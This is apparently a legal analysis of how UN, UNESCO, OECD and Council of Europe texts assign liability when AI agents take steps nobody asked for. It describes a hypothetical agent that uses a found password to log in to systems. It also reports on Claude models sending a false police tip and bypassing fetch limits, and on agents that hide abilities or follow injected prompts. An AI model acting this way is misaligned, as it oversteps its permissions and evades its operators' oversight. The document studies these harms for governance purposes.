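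Some lawyers hope to fill in these details from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, cautions that the usual controls on human agents, such as bonuses, monitoring and punishment, depend on actions that people can understand and decisions made at a human pace. It also describes proposals to reduce liability for deployers that log and disclose what their agents do. Such a law would give investigators the records that paragraph 43 calls for. But the customer would lose part of her claim, so a drafter might prefer to require the logs outright.

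### The bar on legal personality

Paragraph 68 also provides that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". On its own, the requirement that responsibility lie with "natural or legal persons" would allow a state to give an agent legal personality and make it liable. Paragraph 68 prevents this, and so does the word "existing" in paragraph 35, which excludes a new type of entity created for machines.

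This is the clearest statement of the tool framing's normative sense in the four texts, but it has little legal force. States should "take into account" that AI systems should not have personality, and UNESCO recommends that they apply the whole text voluntarily. A parliament that created electronic persons would depart from a recommendation its government may have helped adopt, but would not break a treaty.

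The bar is also easy to evade, because a company whose only asset is a subscription to an AI agent is an existing legal entity. If the owner of the shipping firm ran the invoice agent through such a company, the arrangement would satisfy paragraphs 35 and 68, but the freight customer would have a valid claim against a company that could not pay. Requiring operators to hold minimum capital or insurance would protect her better than the bar does.

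The bar also does not prevent a state from setting rules for how agents behave, such as a rule against using passwords that nobody gave them. It only means that a developer or operator, not the agent, must answer for a breach.

### Ceding control to an agent

Paragraph 36 of the UNESCO recommendation allows people to rely on AI systems "in decision-making and acting", so UNESCO anticipated systems that act. But the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains with humans, and an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

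This works well when somebody makes a recognisable decision to hand over control. The shipping firm decided to let the agent deliver invoices, but nobody there decided to give it control of the domain settings, which it gained by finding a password. The paragraph still puts responsibility on humans, but it doesn't help to choose between the IT department, which gave the agent access to the shared files, and the office manager, who set the deadline.

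Paragraph 26 has a similar weakness. It requires a human to make the final decision in cases "understood to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse", so someone has to understand the impact beforehand. A bank can do that once for all the decisions of a system that scores loan applications. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so it may change the domain settings before anyone has considered the consequences. A drafter can fix this by requiring the operator to list in advance what the agent may do alone and to block everything else until a person approves it.

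United Nations University applies the recommendation to agents in an article on why they need boundaries. It argues that agents built on language models have no grounded understanding of consequences, do not experience loss and do not genuinely bear responsibility, and it cites UNESCO in support of human oversight. Being unable to experience loss does not by itself rule out legal responsibility, because the law holds companies responsible and they do not experience loss either. The point about consequences is more useful because it gives a reason to have a person check the steps that could do serious damage, whatever compensation the law requires afterwards.

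An agent's unintended act fits best under paragraph 27, which provides that "unwanted harms" should be avoided, addressed, prevented and eliminated throughout the life cycle. The paragraph covers attacks separately and does not require anyone to have misused the system, so the loss of the booking site clearly falls within it. But it does not specify who must prevent such harms, so the reader has to return to the roles in paragraph 42.

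### Resolution 78/265: AI as a means to development

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on governing AI in March 2024. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the resolution, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The resolution probably won such broad support because it places few demands on governments regarding liability.

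The resolution treats AI as a tool in the instrumental sense, as a means to development. In paragraph 2, the UN General Assembly resolves to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems to speed up progress towards the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The standard for such systems should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access to its benefits.

The preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as non-military systems that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical and respectful of human rights throughout their life cycle. An agent that breaks into a domain account is hardly reliable, so the definition excludes it. This exclusion matters less than it would in a statute, because the passages on risks and human rights refer simply to "artificial intelligence systems". But a law that used the same definition to set its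 scope would exclude the badly behaved systems it was meant to cover.

#### The life cycle and "improper or malicious" conduct

The resolution lists eleven stages of the life cycle, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The list works well for agents because it separates development, when the developer trains the model, from deployment and operation, when the IT department sets the permissions and the agent acts. It also includes procurement, when the firm chooses the agent.

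The passage on harm is narrower. It recognises that the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI systems pose risks, for instance where they lack adequate safeguards or conflict with international law. It mentions a greater risk of accidents among the possible results. The harm therefore starts with something a person did badly or with bad intent. If the IT department left passwords where the agent could read them, one can call that improper deployment. If everyone took adequate safeguards and the agent still logged in, the passage doesn't cover what happened. The passage is in the preamble, so it imposes no duty in either case.

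Paragraph 6(b) encourages states to promote the testing and mitigation of risks during design and development and before deployment. These measures come too early to catch the steps an agent chooses in a particular task, though paragraph 6(e) adds risk monitoring across the whole life cycle.

Paragraph 6(c) best covers an unintended act. In it, the Assembly encourages mechanisms for users and third parties to report technical vulnerabilities and, as appropriate, misuses and "artificial intelligence incidents" after deployment. Since the paragraph lists incidents alongside misuses, an incident need not be anyone's misuse. The freight customer could report the dead booking page under such a scheme, but she would not get any money from it.

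#### Oversight and redress in paragraph 6(k)

Paragraph 6(k) encourages states to promote human oversight of AI systems that "make or support decisions impacting end-users". It gives as examples the review of automated decisions or, "where appropriate and relevant", human alternatives or "effective redress and accountability" for those adversely affected by automated decisions.

The wording suits a welfare office that uses software to refuse a claim, because the claimant receives a decision and can ask an official to review it. It fits the invoice agent less well, for three reasons. Logging in to an account is a step in a task and not obviously a decision about anybody. The freight customer never used the agent, so she qualifies only if "those adversely impacted" covers more than end-users. A review after the event comes too late for the day's bookings. A drafter who adapts the paragraph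 to agents should replace "automated decisions" with "decisions and actions" and add a check before actions that could do serious harm.

The sentence's structure also weakens its provision for redress. Redress is one example of how to promote oversight, joined to the others by "or", so a state could review decisions without offering redress. Unlike UNESCO's paragraph 68, paragraph 6 contains no request that states introduce liability rules.

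In paragraph 5, which is firmer, the Assembly calls on all member states and, where applicable, others to avoid or stop using any AI system that nobody can operate "in compliance with international human rights law", or that poses undue risks to human rights. This would support switching off an agent that repeatedly leaked medical records, but not one that merely cost businesses money.

*UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, mentions companies mainly towards the end. Paragraph 8 lists designers, developers, evaluators, deployers and users, but only as people who need safeguards, standards and tools. Paragraph 9 encourages the private sector to obey applicable laws and follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. A company's responsibility for its agent therefore depends on laws outside the resolution.

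### The other Assembly resolutions and the military exclusion

Later resolutions divide the subject into narrower topics. Resolution 78/311, which China led and the Assembly adopted in July 2024, aims to help developing countries build AI capacity. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set up an intergovernmental Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel whose definition omits objectives. The Assembly also adopted resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023 and resolution 79/239 on military AI more broadly a year later.

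| Text | Sense of the tool framing | Where an agent's unintended act fits |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Normative | "Unwanted harms" (paragraph 27), for which AI actors answer according to role (paragraph 42) |
| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Mainly instrumental | An "incident" that people can report (paragraph 6(c)), with no rule on payment |
| Resolution 78/311, 2024 | Instrumental | Outside its subject |
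| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | Normative, since it affirms that international law applies to military AI | Under existing international law, which mainly binds states |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | None, since it sets up institutions | A topic that the panel and the dialogue may examine |

Resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 both exclude military AI. The exclusion in 79/325 is explicit, so the panel left autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks out of its report.

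ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a statement from a group that campaigns for free expression, criticises resolution 78/265 for excluding military AI. It argues that blanket exemptions for national security and the military are inconsistent with international law, and that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" should apply to military systems at least as much as to civilian ones. The first objection goes too far if it means that the resolution frees armies from the law, because the resolution leaves the existing law of war and human rights law unchanged. The second is stronger, because an agent that takes a step nobody asked for can do far more damage in a military network than in a shipping firm.

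Drafters will find it hard to define where the military domain ends. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, lists border security, counter-piracy and counter-terrorism among the military and security applications of AI. In many countries civilian agencies do some of this work. The same commercial agent might also handle invoices for a shipping firm and for a naval base. An exclusion based on "domain" leaves it unclear whether it applies because of the product, the customer or the task. Excluding a specified use, such as the conduct of military operations, would be clearer and would keep an army's ordinary office work within the text.

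### The UN Panel's "governance step change"

The United Nations panel that resolution 79/325 created published its preliminary report in July 2026. The report goes further on agents than any of these resolutions. Under the heading "Agentic artificial intelligence is a governance step change", the panel concludes that institutions built to oversee static models and software with a human in the loop do not fit systems that act in the world, which can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop".

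The conclusion carries weight because the panel's members come from every region and support the report by broad consensus. But it does not commit any government. The members serve in a personal capacity and need not endorse every point, and the report does not represent the views of the United Nations, according to a disclaimer. A drafter can cite the conclusion as evidence about agents, but not as a position that states have accepted.

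#### The panel's reasons

Some of the panel's reasons concern control. It finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and reports growing evidence that some already violate them. Current oversight methods don't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Agents are also starting to direct other agents, and testing one agent at a time cannot reveal the problems that arise when several interact.

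Outsiders can also misdirect an agent. Prompt injection through documentation or code made widely used coding agents run malicious commands, and the highest success rate was 84%. This matters for responsibility because an operator who lets an agent read material from strangers can no longer treat a successful attack as a freak event.

The panel's most useful finding for drafters is that human oversight is not yet "operationalized as a measurable requirement". Nobody has settled when a person should intervene, which actions must be reversible or who is accountable. Placing a reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The panel would rather assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, that depend heavily on context or ethical judgment, or that no program can yet verify.

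This is a serious problem for paragraph 36 of the UNESCO recommendation and paragraph 6(k) of the Assembly's resolution, which both rely on human oversight without specifying what counts as enough. UNESCO asked states in paragraph 64 to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". Five years later, the panel's report shows that oversight of agents still has no such standard. An operator could employ someone to approve hundreds of an agent's commands an hour and claim to have complied with either text.

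A drafter could also borrow the panel's view that evaluators should assess the deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users, rather than the model alone. In the invoice case, a developer who tested only the model would not have learned that the shipping firm kept passwords in its shared files.

#### What the panel says about liability

The panel addresses liability for agents in only one sentence, which concludes that liability, oversight and incident-reporting frameworks need to account for "attribution and operational control". It does not propose a rule, and elsewhere it lists how liability law can adapt to models that change weekly as a matter for deeper study. It also thinks that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. This is slightly at odds with the talk of a step change, but the two are consistent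 if the panel means that familiar devices such as liability and incident reporting need new content for agents.

A human can still be responsible when an agent acts "without an identifiable human in the loop". Nobody at the shipping firm was watching when the agent edited the domain settings, but investigators can easily find out who gave it access to the shared files. UNESCO's paragraph 35 requires a responsible person for each stage of the life cycle, but it does not require someone to be present at each step. The panel's evidence therefore undermines the rules on oversight much more than the rule that people and organisations must answer for harm.

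The panel's finding about design and deployment decisions, which Salvaggio quotes, comes from the chapter on information and democracy and concerns systems that target people and amplify content. It is good evidence about social media and persuasive chatbots, but a drafter should not cite it as a finding about agents.

The report may have a more immediate effect on liability as a warning. At its launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). If a court asks what a careful operator should have foreseen, a public finding that agents sometimes break instructions makes it harder for the operator to claim surprise. That defence could still succeed, because the court may ask whether the operator could have foreseen the type of harm that occurred, not merely that something might go wrong.

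*When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that legal responsibility for harm was the main topic on the second day of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Governments were still debating it almost five years after UNESCO's members had agreed that someone must always be responsible. More evidence should come from the panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. The panel may also issue a brief on legal and judicial systems.

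#### Operational control as a test of role

The panel's reference to operational control could help fill the gap in paragraph 42, because control is one way to measure a party's role. According to the panel's report, developers can best limit misuse of proprietary models, which customers reach through the developer's own servers, though the panel considers even this ability insufficient at present. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and the developer can do almost nothing to stop them.

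The panel is writing about misuse, but the same difference matters for unintended acts. If the invoice agent used a proprietary model, the developer might have been able to detect that agents were using stray passwords across many customers and correct the behavior. If the shipping firm had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, only the firm could have watched or stopped the agent, so a rule based on operational control would put more of the loss on the firm than in the first case.

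Used alone, however, the test would reward a developer for giving up control. Publishing a model's weights would reduce the developer's liability, even though the developer could then no longer correct dangerous behavior in the model. UNESCO's concept of the AI life cycle helps here because it includes design and development as well as operation. A drafter can divide responsibility for what happens while the agent runs according to who controls it, and still hold the developer accountable for how it trained the model and for deciding to release it.

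## Reading the Council of Europe convention: what states must ensure

UNESCO's members agreed in a non-binding recommendation that someone must always answer for harm. Of the four texts, only the Council of Europe convention could make such a commitment legally binding. The convention places duties only on its parties, though, and each party chooses how to carry them out.

### How a framework convention works

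A framework convention sets out broad principles that the states that join must put into practice. Under Article 1(2) of the convention, each party must "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", graded by how severe and how likely the harm is. The treaty itself places no obligations on companies, which are bound only by their own countries' measures.

The convention covers activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The invoice agent is a poor test of it, because a freight customer who can't book for a day has suffered an ordinary commercial loss. In a better hypothetical case, a town's welfare office uses the same kind of agent to send payment notices, and some bounce. The agent finds a caseworker's password in the shared files, logs in to the benefits database to correct the addresses, and by mistake stops the housing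 benefit of 200 tenants.

If the country is a party to the convention, it should already have measures that deal with such a case. A tenant who wants her money would rely on those measures, such as an appeal procedure or a liability statute. Courts in some countries apply treaties directly, but a provision requiring states to adopt measures gives a judge little to apply.

The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) interprets "adopt or maintain" leniently. Existing law can be enough, and measures can consist of guidance, circulars or case law, so a state might join without passing a new statute. The drafters also explain that they did not intend to create any new human rights.

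The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that it is still a supplementary means of interpretation. The Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential, so lawyers have little else to consult besides a feasibility study and four published drafts.

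The feasibility study gave three reasons for preferring a framework to a detailed treaty: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first reason looks sensible in hindsight, because negotiators writing precise duties in 2022 would hardly have had today's agents in mind.

Enforcement is light. Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years and sets up or designates an independent body to oversee compliance, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The tenant cannot take her case to an international court under this treaty. Stoyanova expects the treaty to have influence through the European Court of Human Rights, which often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. When she wrote, that court had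 not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system.

### Activities, and whether an agent's act is one

Article 2 repeats the OECD's 2023 definition, so an agent counts as an AI system no matter who set its objectives. According to the explanatory report, parties may make the definition more precise in their own law "without limiting its scope". A parliament that restored the words "human-defined objectives" would limit that scope.

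Most of the convention's duties apply to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The drafters explain that this covers any activity from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved". Their eight examples include data collection, model building, testing, deployment, and operation and monitoring. They kept the list out of the treaty because the activities depend on the technology and change over time.

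The phrase "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" lets the treaty avoid deciding whether an AI system is a tool or an actor. Training a model or granting it access is an activity whether or not the resulting system has aims of its own. A treaty on the "use" of AI would treat it as a tool and leave out training, while one on the "acts" of AI systems would treat them as actors, which would be hard to reconcile with UNESCO's refusal to give them legal personality.

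Some of the convention's wording is not neutral. Article 5 refers to AI systems as one would to tools, requiring measures so that they "are not used to undermine" democratic institutions, while Article 16 deals with "risks posed by artificial intelligence systems". In their comment on human dignity, the drafters also warn against anthropomorphising AI systems in a way that interferes with that dignity.

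It is less clear whether the agent's own login is an activity. Article 3(1)(a) covers activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf", and an agent is neither, although the words "no matter which actor" might seem to include the login. The French text, which is equally authentic, also suggests that the login is not an activity. It refers to *activités menées*, activities that someone carries out, where the English has only "activities within the lifecycle". All eight of the drafters' examples are things that people and organisations do.

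The better reading is therefore that the login occurred during an activity, the welfare office's operation of the agent, but was not itself an activity. That is enough to bring the tenants' loss within the treaty, because Article 9 covers adverse impacts "resulting from" activities, so the particular step that caused the damage need not be one that anybody undertook.

The distinction starts to matter once nobody is operating the agent. Suppose its operator goes bankrupt and the agent keeps running on a prepaid server. A lawyer would then have to show that the harm resulted from an earlier activity, such as deployment or training. The convention has no standard for how close that connection must be. Stoyanova finds that the drafters struggled with this throughout, and counts at least six expressions for the link between AI and human rights in the December 2023 draft.

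The earliest drafts of the convention regulated "activities" and also defined three roles: "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject". According to Stoyanova, all three disappeared from the draft of July 2023, together with the direct regulation of private actors. The word "activities" is therefore not why the convention names no developer or operator, and a drafter can keep that neutral word and put the roles back.

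### What states must ensure, and what they need only seek

The convention's verbs differ in strength, so anyone who borrows a clause should check its verb. Parties must take measures to "ensure" accountability, but for adverse impacts, the measures need only "seek to ensure" that these are "adequately addressed". Parties must "promote" reliability "as appropriate", and each "is called upon" to enable supervised test environments.

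#### Oversight

Article 8 requires measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The explanatory report gives a very long list of possible forms of oversight, including ethical guidelines and awareness programmes as well as audits and supervisory authorities. Article 8 does not mention human oversight, which the explanatory report only encourages. The report also concedes that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular result.

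The passage that best fits agents is in the gloss on Article 15, which covers safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The drafters call for people to review decisions beforehand or afterwards. Where appropriate, the system should also have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and its supervisors should have the necessary training and authority. The welfare office would have imposed such a constraint by keeping the caseworker's password where the agent could not read it, but not by merely instructing the agent not to use it.

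The drafters considered systems that might get round their limits, but dealt with these systems only in the explanatory report, and only "where appropriate". A party could therefore let public bodies run agents without such constraints and still argue that it had complied.

#### Accountability and responsibility

Article 9 requires parties to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for the adverse impacts of AI activities on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It applies even if nobody intended the impact or was careless, so it covers the mistake in the benefits database, but it does not specify who must be held accountable.

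According to the explanatory report, those "responsible for the activities" should be answerable, and investigators should be able to identify which "specific individuals or entities" took an action or decision, with allowance for their different roles. Possible means include civil and criminal liability and specific duties for operators. This is close to paragraph 42 of the UNESCO recommendation and has the same gap, because countries with very different liability rules could all claim to follow Article 9.

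There is disagreement over how much the word "ensure" requires of states. The explanatory report describes the duty to protect human rights in Article 4 as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Stoyanova objects that this cannot be right if the required result is that no harm occurs. Under human rights law, whether a state is in breach depends on what it knew, whether it could have prevented the harm, and whether it would have been reasonable to act. If the required result is only that the state regulates, the label adds little, because the state still decides how.

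Her argument applies to Article 9 too. A state breaks the treaty if its law has no way of making anyone answer for an impact such as one agent stopping the benefits of 200 tenants. The impact alone is not a breach. A fault rule comes close to this failure if victims can never obtain the agent's logs.

#### Remedies

Article 14 is narrower than Article 9. It requires accessible and effective remedies for "violations of human rights", and only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require them. A court might find that the stopped payments had an adverse impact on the tenants without finding a violation, and Article 14 would then give them no remedy.

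The article also requires parties to ensure that someone documents how such systems are used and gives the records to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, "where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself". That last phrase is useful for agents. The tenant may be unable to point to any decision about her, since the agent was only correcting addresses, but she can contest the office's use of an agent that could reach the database.

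These duties apply only to systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and each party decides which systems meet that threshold. The same agent might fall below it at the shipping firm and above it at the welfare office, so a regulator has to consider where an agent is used and what it can access, rather than the product's name.

Earlier drafts of the convention gave individuals more rights than the final text does. Stoyanova lists rights to see the relevant records, to have a person review the outcome and to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The final text replaced the right to know with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" notification, as appropriate for the context.

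#### Risk management

Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks before anything goes wrong. These measures should apply repeatedly throughout the life cycle and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant modifications. The explanatory report adds reversibility to the factors to consider, which is relevant to an agent that can delete files.

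The measures must take account of a system's "context and intended use". Nobody intended the agent to enter the benefits database, so a review of intended use alone would have missed that risk. A review of the context would have done better, because the context included passwords in the shared files.

The other is "significantly modified". If the IT department gives the agent access to a second database, the model and the software stay the same, yet the agent can do far more harm. According to the drafters, life-cycle activities may start again when there are substantial changes "in the system or its intended use". New permissions are not clearly a change in either. A clause for agents should list a change of access among the modifications that require a new test.

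The convention has no risk classes. The first draft had three, including one for systems that states would have had to ban, but Stoyanova reports that the drafters removed the classes within months. On bans, the final text requires each party only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

She argues that this does not necessarily make the obligations weaker than those in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a system in a sensitive area can avoid being classified as high-risk if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The provider of an agent that corrects addresses could try to claim this exception, but the convention has no equivalent.

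Stoyanova is right about which systems the convention covers but less convincing about what states must then do, because a broad duty with little fixed content is hard to breach. The convention also loses most of its advantage within the EU. In its declaration on ratifying, reproduced by the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU says it will apply the principles to private actors through the AI Act, which means the Act's exceptions will apply too.

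### Three limits on scope

#### Private companies

Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. The party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

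According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU and Norway have chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The other 18 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had not declared a choice by October 2026 and can wait to do so until they ratify.

"Other appropriate measures" may include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since neither necessarily requires legislation. She is right about the legal requirements, but a declaration like Norway's at least gives critics a list of principles to hold the government to.

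A single incident with an agent can involve both public and private actors, which the convention treats differently. The welfare office is a public authority, and the contractor runs the agent on its behalf, so the full convention applies to both. The developer acted on its own behalf, since it trained the model for all its customers, probably before the town had signed anything. Whether the convention's principles apply to the training that made the agent likely to use a stray password depends on which party regulates the developer and what that party has declared. If no party regulates the developer, the town's own country can still set conditions for selling the agent there.

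#### National security and defence

Article 3(2) allows parties not to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of [their] national security interests", although other international law still applies. Article 3(4) excludes national defence. The explanatory report limits the security exception to activities that actually serve national security interests. Ordinary police work remains within the convention's scope, as do dual-use systems insofar as they are meant for purposes other than national security.

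The exception depends on what people are using the system for, but an agent can take steps outside that activity, whether or not the activity concerns national security. Suppose an intelligence service sets an agent to trace a hacker, and the agent gets into a hospital's patient records. The step served no security interest, but it happened during a security activity, so the state would argue that it need not apply the convention, which would leave the patients to rely on general human rights law. If the welfare office's agent came across a classified file, the office's work would not become a matter of national security.

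To protect the patients, a drafter could limit the exception to steps necessary for the security purpose. Governments would probably resist this because they would have to tell a court what the purpose was.

#### Research and development

Under Article 3(3), the convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities have "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once systems become available, the drafters expect them to comply in principle, "including in regard to their design and development", so the developer's earlier choices are exempt only temporarily.

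The exemption clearly covers a chatbot that answers invented questions in a laboratory. An agent under test can do harm if the test gives it a route to real people or their data, such as a live internet connection or a copy of a real customer register. Because the wording refers to potential, a test can fall outside the exemption even if no harm occurred and nobody intended the agent to leave the test. A developer who wants to rely on the exemption therefore has good reason to isolate the test environment. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies if the isolation fails in a way that nobody expected. A state could argue that the test as designed had no potential for harm, while a victim would reply that the outcome proves it did.

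"Made available for use" is also vague. Developers may let their own staff use a model for weeks before customers get it, and the convention does not specify whether availability inside one company counts. A text covering agents should end the exemption when anyone first uses the system for real work.

### Ratification to December 2026

The convention has not yet received the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, as did the Dutch Treaty Database in late October. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Because four were still missing in late October, it cannot bind anyone before 1 February 2027.

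Fifteen Council of Europe member states have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. According to the leaflet, all G7 members have also signed. France, Germany and Italy did so only through the EU, since none of them appears separately in the Dutch list.

Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, argues in a quote in the leaflet that AI laws "cannot apply only to the AI we know today". Amending the convention to address agents would be slow, because every party has to accept an amendment, and the drafters expected states to make major changes through separate protocols. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties could act faster by recommending an interpretation, for instance that harm from an agent's unplanned step "results from" the activity of operating it. The recommendation would not be binding, but according to the explanatory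 report, parties should take it into account in good faith.

### The four texts and the five questions

None of the four texts names the party that pays when an agent does something nobody intended. They differ in how close they come.

| Question | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation | Resolution 78/265 | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the system's objectives come from? | "Explicit or implicit objectives", with no owner named | Left open; the description includes planning | Left open; no technical definition | Same as the OECD |
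| Who bears the duties? | Governments and AI actors; users listed separately | Member states and AI actors, including end-users | Mainly states, mostly through encouragement | Parties only; companies through each party's own measures |
| At which stages? | Planning to retirement | Whole life cycle, including trade and financing | "Pre-design" to decommissioning | Design to retirement, with an exemption for research before a system is available |
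| What happens with an unintended act? | People must be able to override or stop the system; no rule on payment | AI actors answer according to their role; no rule on shares | People can report an "incident"; no rule on payment | Parties must ensure that someone answers for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy or the rule of law, under liability rules they choose |
| What remedy and legal status? | Information to challenge an output; silent on status | Investigation and redress; no legal personality for AI | Redress as one option among several; silent on status | Remedies for human rights violations and a right to complain; silent on status |

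## Tracing responsibility when an agent does something nobody asked for

None of the four texts names the party that pays for an unintended act, so anyone who wants to apply them to a real incident first has to find out who decided what. Four steps are enough for most cases:

1. *Fix the act and the harm.* Write down what the agent did, when, and on whose system. Then write down separately who lost what, because an alarming act may have cost nobody anything.
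2. *List who set the goal, the permissions, the environment and the monitoring.* The environment is everything the agent can come across while it works, such as websites, files and other agents. Use names instead of roles, since the same company may appear four times.
3. *Ask what each of them could foresee and prevent.* The question is whether they could foresee this kind of event, such as an agent using a password it finds, and not the exact command.
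4. *Ask what each text requires of each of them.* Where a text has no answer, note the question that national law has to settle.

A lawyer who starts with the fourth step will soon be arguing about whether a company counts as an "AI actor" before anyone knows if it could have stopped the agent. The second step focuses on decisions people made. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* similarly recommends that the law focus more on who delegated authority to the system and less on whether a human is nominally in the loop.

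The procedure works whether or not the agent is a tool. In a paper that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject the view that AI systems are "mere tools" but still argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons.

### A false tip about a murder

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported four kinds of action that the company had not intended its Claude models to take. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considers the real-world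 impact minimal.

The incident the public knows most about is a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which the Associated Press described in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Fortune, 2026). On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on one of them. The police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and gone no further. The tip therefore did almost no harm, although a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope.

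The second step gives an odd result for the goal. A person at Anthropic had instructed the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police site came up at random, and the model generated the task of sending a tip. Nobody at Anthropic chose to contact the police, let alone to mislead them. But Anthropic let the model submit forms, ran it on the live web and was responsible for monitoring it, so Anthropic fills every role on the list.

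Anthropic could have foreseen this risk. Anyone who picks web pages at random will sooner or later pick one with a form that goes to a real person, and a model instructed to carry out tasks may well fill it in. Anthropic could have used saved copies of the pages or blocked submissions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This later precaution suggests that prevention was feasible, though it doesn't prove earlier negligence, and US courts generally don't admit such evidence for that purpose.

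According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. Because people give models vague tasks every day, Anthropic says it also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that screen for unwanted behaviour. It hardly matters whether the wording or the training was more at fault for the false tip, because Anthropic was responsible for both. But it would matter if a business had written the task for a model it rented, because the business would blame the model for not stopping and the developer would blame the task.

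Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip seems different because no restriction appears to have blocked the model. This distinction affects the third step. Whoever writes a vague task can make it more precise, but the developer who trained the model is usually better placed to correct it when it ignores a clear limit.

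The texts are easy to apply here. Anthropic is accountable under clause 1.5 of the OECD Recommendation, and paragraph 42 of the UNESCO recommendation assigns it ethical responsibility and liability, which no other party shares. The General Assembly resolution only encourages states to act. The Council of Europe convention is not in force, and a tip that only reached a spam folder would hardly count as an adverse impact on human rights or the rule of law. So the non-binding OECD and UNESCO texts assign responsibility correctly, even though no person chose the act. The police department can't recover anything under them because it lost almost nothing.

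#### The delay in telling the police

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it. If that is right, the discovery took at least 62 days, and Anthropic called the police at most 19 days later.

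Many reporting deadlines run from the date of discovery. A duty to notify the victim within three days of discovery would have shortened the 19 days between discovery and notification, but not the 62 days before discovery. To shorten that longer period, a legal text would have to require the operator to review its agents' actions within a set time.

None of the four texts sets a time limit for either. The nearest provision is paragraph 6(c) of the resolution, which encourages channels for users and third parties to report incidents. It would not have helped the police, who did not know there was an incident to report. Paragraph 43 of UNESCO's text calls for systems that investigators can trace, but even a complete log does not help a victim until someone reads it.

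### When another company builds the test

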